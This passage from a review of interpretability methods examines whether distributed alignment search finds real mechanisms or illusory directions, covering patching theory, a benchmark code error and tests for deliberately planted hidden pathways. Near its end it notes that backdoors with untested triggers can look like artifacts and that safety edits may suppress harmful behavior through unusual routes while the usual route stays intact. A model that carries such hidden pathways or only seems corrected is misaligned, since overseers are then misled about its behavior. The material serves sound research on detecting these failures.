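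The same mechanism may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers that causal tracing did not identify as important. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits with interventions along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention almost completely failed to install the false fact. ROME can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that does not store the fact.

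### The reply

Several developers of DAS disputed this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They reject the word "illusion" and describe these effects as "simply facts about how networks work". One of their objections is that a good direction can also fail the test of removing the disconnected part.

One example is neuron 3 in the small network, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). The output depends on the state only through the direction (0, 2, 1), so neuron 3's direction splits into a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching with the connected part alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8, which is only 20% of the original effect. The same calculation gives 40% for the illusory direction, so neuron 3's direction, the good one, does worse on this test.

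This result depends on leaving the connected part shorter than length 1. The usual formula for patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1. If the connected parts are rescaled to that length, both directions keep their full effect, because their connected parts point the same way. Either way, the test cannot identify the illusory direction in this network. It could be informative for the MLP in GPT-2 small, whose output has 768 dimensions, but the −8% from patching the whole MLP is better evidence that the layer does not ordinarily send the signal.

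In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question whether the MLP direction has an effect worth explaining. It flipped 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they regard as a failure to find relevant structure. They point out that a large percentage fall in logit difference can be trivial. If a patch lowers a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. This example fits the IOI experiment poorly, since the model started with an average logit difference of about 3.5. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often contribute to one signal, so a single component that moves the logit difference halfway has a substantial effect.

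The objection is stronger for factual recall, where Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may simply produce the answer it was trained to produce. The conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), acknowledges that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset.

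The two groups agree on the IOI measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the directions they found in the MLP flipped about 4% of answers, and those in the residual stream flipped 70%.

### Whole-state patching as a reference

Even the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than the whole residual stream, 140.7% compared with 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, investigate where this kind of excess comes from. They compare it with whole-state patching, which copies the entire state from the source run. This involves no training, so its effect comes only from what the network computed on the two inputs.

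Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between the two states, and let w be the gradient, the rate at which the preference for the source's answer rises as the state changes. To first order, meaning that later layers respond in proportion to the change, the effects are

whole state: w · Δ

direction d: (w · d)(d · Δ).

The changes along a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to Δ, so their effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of changing the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the effects of the remaining directions add up to a negative number.

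Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this in two dimensions. The inputs differ only in the first coordinate, with Δ = (1, 0), but the output responds equally to both, with w = (1, 1).

| What is patched | Change in the state | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction halfway between Δ and w, (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Direction at right angles to it, (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

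Only the first coordinate differs between the two inputs, but the halfway direction has a larger effect than the first coordinate because it also moves the second. When the whole state is patched, the last direction in the table moves the second coordinate back. A larger effect is therefore not evidence that a direction isolates the variable better.

With many pairs of inputs, the effect of every possible direction comes from a single matrix:

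M = average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ).

The average effect of d is dᵀMd. It ranges from the smallest eigenvalue of M to the largest, and the eigenvalues sum to the whole-state effect. In the example, M has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0) and eigenvalues 1.207 and −0.207. For a single pair, the largest eigenvalue is ½(w · Δ + |w||Δ|), which is greater than the whole-state effect unless w and Δ point the same way.

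If w were (0, 1) instead, the first coordinate would be disconnected and the second dormant. Patching the whole state would then have no effect, while patching along the halfway direction would have an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues describe this form of the illusion.

However, an illusory direction does not always have an unusually large effect. In the three-neuron network, the combined direction moves the output from 1 to 5, just as whole-state patching does, so comparing the two effects would not show that the direction is illusory. The most effective direction in that network would move the output to about 9.3.

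### Changing only the training objective

The training objective determines which effect DAS finds within the range the network allows. Cross-entropy favors larger effects until the model is almost certain of the source's answer. A squared-error loss can instead target a particular effect size and penalize overshooting it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared training objectives for distributed alignment search (DAS) in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the last state before the output, where replacing the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. They call this the total effect. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the models' median effects ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect. When DAS started from the same directions but was trained with a squared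 error that targeted the total effect, its effect was typically within about 3% of that target.

For tasks with two possible answers, they could predict the largest effect before training anything. If θ is the angle between the average change in the state and the direction the output responds to, then

largest effect / whole-state effect = ½(1 + 1/cos θ).

The median angle was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives about 3.3. The formula's typical error was 2% to 6% in the models used to test it.

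A second difference between the inputs might have caused the excess by counteracting the first. For example, sentences with singular and plural subjects may also use different nouns. Tanyel and Ayvaz built pairs that differed only in number, and the excess stayed about the same size. Testing on new pairs would not necessarily remove the excess either, because a direction can move every pair too far in the same way.

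Tests inside six small models covered 18,221 places, each a combination of a layer and a part of the sentence. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when a second part of the sentence was patched at the same time. Most of those DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect.

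Much of the excess of DAS over whole-state patching involved attention. In one test sentence, a movie review, whole-state patching at the word "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced about 10% of the total effect, and DAS produced 86%. The trained direction had made the end of the sentence attend more to that word. Holding the attention patterns of later layers fixed reduced the DAS effect to 9%. Across all the places tested, fixing attention removed 58% of the excess but only 10% of the whole-state effect.

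Inside the network, directions optimized with a squared error still overshot whole-state patching almost as much as those optimized with cross-entropy when the target was the total effect, because most individual places contribute only part of that effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the target to the whole-state effect measured at each place, most of the excess disappeared. This shows that the objective controls the size of the effect, but not that the network uses the resulting direction, since many directions can have the same effect.

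A direction can also have a larger effect than whole-state patching without being trained. Outside the IOI task, the average difference between states had about 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching, and the average gradient had 0.93 times that effect. The untrained direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect.

The first-order theory is less accurate inside the network than at the last state. Its ranking of places by predicted excess only partly matched their ranking by actual excess, with an average correlation of 0.62. At 4,894 places, DAS exceeded the predicted maximum in at least one training run, mostly through attention.

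### A benchmark that rewards larger effects

These results affect how to interpret CausalGym, a benchmark that compares seven methods for locating grammatical information by how strongly their interventions change the output. In its published results, DAS has a median score two to three times that of whole-state patching, depending on model size.

Part of the published comparison is unreliable. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps the token positions of the base and source inputs, an error that affects 19 of the 29 tasks. In the ten unaffected tasks, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 comparisons, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. After correcting the code, they reran the 19 affected tasks at five model sizes, and DAS again beat whole-state patching every time.

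DAS scored higher than whole-state patching, but little of the gap came from finding better places to intervene. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used whole-state patching at the places where DAS did best, patching scored about the same as at its own best places. Nearly the whole gap therefore consisted of effects that copying the source state does not produce.

CausalGym also has a selectivity score, which is a method's main score minus its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. On that measure, DAS was no better than whole-state patching on the median task at seven of the nine model sizes. The benchmark's main ranking therefore shows that DAS is good at changing the output, but not that it locates grammatical information more accurately.

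### States outside the natural set

Patching with real values can still produce an unnatural state. Grant and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that, for most shapes of the natural set, patching enough pairs will eventually produce such a state.

The paper's simplest example has two coordinates. Suppose the natural states for some class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is √2 from the center and therefore outside the disc. Swapping coordinates can produce a point outside any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, because only a box allows every permitted value of one coordinate to go with every permitted value of the others. DAS also swaps coordinates, along axes it learns,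 so it has the same problem unless the natural states form a box along those axes.

Grant and colleagues call a state divergent if it lies outside the natural set. The divergence is harmless if it does not affect the output of later layers. For example, patching might change a value from 2 to 5 when later layers depend only on whether that value is positive. The divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs of that kind.

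One example of a hidden pathway uses a small classifier that adds up the outputs of three neurons and chooses class A if the sum is above 0. A researcher tries to turn class B states into class A states by adding the average difference between the classes.

| State | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
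| Either natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, after patching | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, after patching | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patched states count as class A, and their sums are the same two values that natural class A states produce, so the patching looks completely successful from the output alone. But the first patched state reaches its sum through neuron 3, which is inactive on every natural input. A researcher would have to check which neurons were active to discover this, because comparing the size of the effect with a natural one would not reveal it.

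One possible remedy is to train for natural states as well as the right output. Grant and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each patched state toward the average of natural states with the intended values. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of DAS. They caution that a smaller divergence does not rule out active hidden pathways.

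### Detecting hidden pathways

Liu and Chen used their planted pathways to check whether any test can detect pernicious divergence. Distance from natural activations had been an unreliable indicator, so they developed a test that examines later layers instead.

The test repeats an intervention while keeping each later MLP neuron within its range on natural inputs with the same answer. If much of the preference for the new answer disappears, the intervention depended on unusual activity. When the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, the test scored 0.82 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the test scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A version that first moves the activity toward similar natural examples did better in most of those cases but was still at chance on one task in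 Qwen2.5-7B.

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the models with planted pathways. When those pathways could push neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the task of choosing "he" or "she" depended mainly on them. On subject–verb agreement, DAS mostly used the model's own mechanism in GPT-2 small, but in Qwen2.5-7B, 47% to 76% of its successes depended mainly on planted pathways.

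These pathways were deliberately made easy to exploit. Overshooting a natural value by one standard deviation typically moved the logit difference by about 3. The results show that DAS uses a convenient hidden pathway when one exists, but they don't show how often ordinary training creates one.

Penalizing unnatural activity in later layers helped in GPT-2 small. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied mainly on the visible pathways fell from nearly 100% to less than 5%, while the overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty was much less effective when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carry the real signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its successes still depended on the planted pathways.

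Qwen2.5-7B was the exception to Liu and Chen's low figures for unmodified models. When they barred DAS from some of its main directions, about 30% of the successes on subject–verb agreement appeared to depend on neurons outside their usual range. They could not confirm that these successes used the wrong mechanism, because there was no planted pathway to switch off.

These low figures do not rule out the effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured at thousands of places, where DAS changed the output without a matching whole-state effect. Liu and Chen restricted only MLP neurons at the last token, so their test does not cover the changes in attention that most of the effect at those places depended on. The test also caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its usual range.

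### An artifact or a real capacity

Whether such an effect is a mistake depends on what the researcher wants to know. An effect that needs an unnatural state is an artifact if the researcher is studying how the network normally computes an answer. A researcher who relied on the MLP direction in GPT-2 small would then be wrong about where the model handles name order. But the same effect is a correct result if the researcher wants to know whether someone can control the answer by editing the state. Liu and Chen make this distinction, and it explains much of the dispute between Makelov and colleagues, who want to know what the model uses, and Wu and colleagues, who say that well-supported cases would be interesting evidence of latent causal structure.

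The case is harder when patching along a direction produces a state that never occurs in the experiment but could occur elsewhere. Suppose a researcher patches the model whose score is 0.2a + 20b, using pairs in which a changes from −1 to 1 and b stays at 0. Patching the whole state raises the score by 0.4. The most effective direction combines a and b almost equally. Patching along it changes a from −1 to about 0 and b from 0 to 1, which raises the score by 20.2, about 50 times as much.

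On these pairs, this is the same illusion as in the three-neuron network, with b as the dormant part. But b is 1 on one input in 10,000, so the search has also found a large effect that an input can produce. In the three-neuron network, neuron 2 is 0 on every possible input, so it can have an effect only if someone edits the network. Whole-state patching cannot distinguish these cases, because it measures only what changes between the chosen inputs. A backdoor that no test input triggers would also look like an artifact until someone found the trigger.

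Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that an edit trained to remove a harmful behavior may suppress it through a route the network does not normally use, leaving the usual route intact. They do not determine whether any input can activate the attention routes that their trained directions used.
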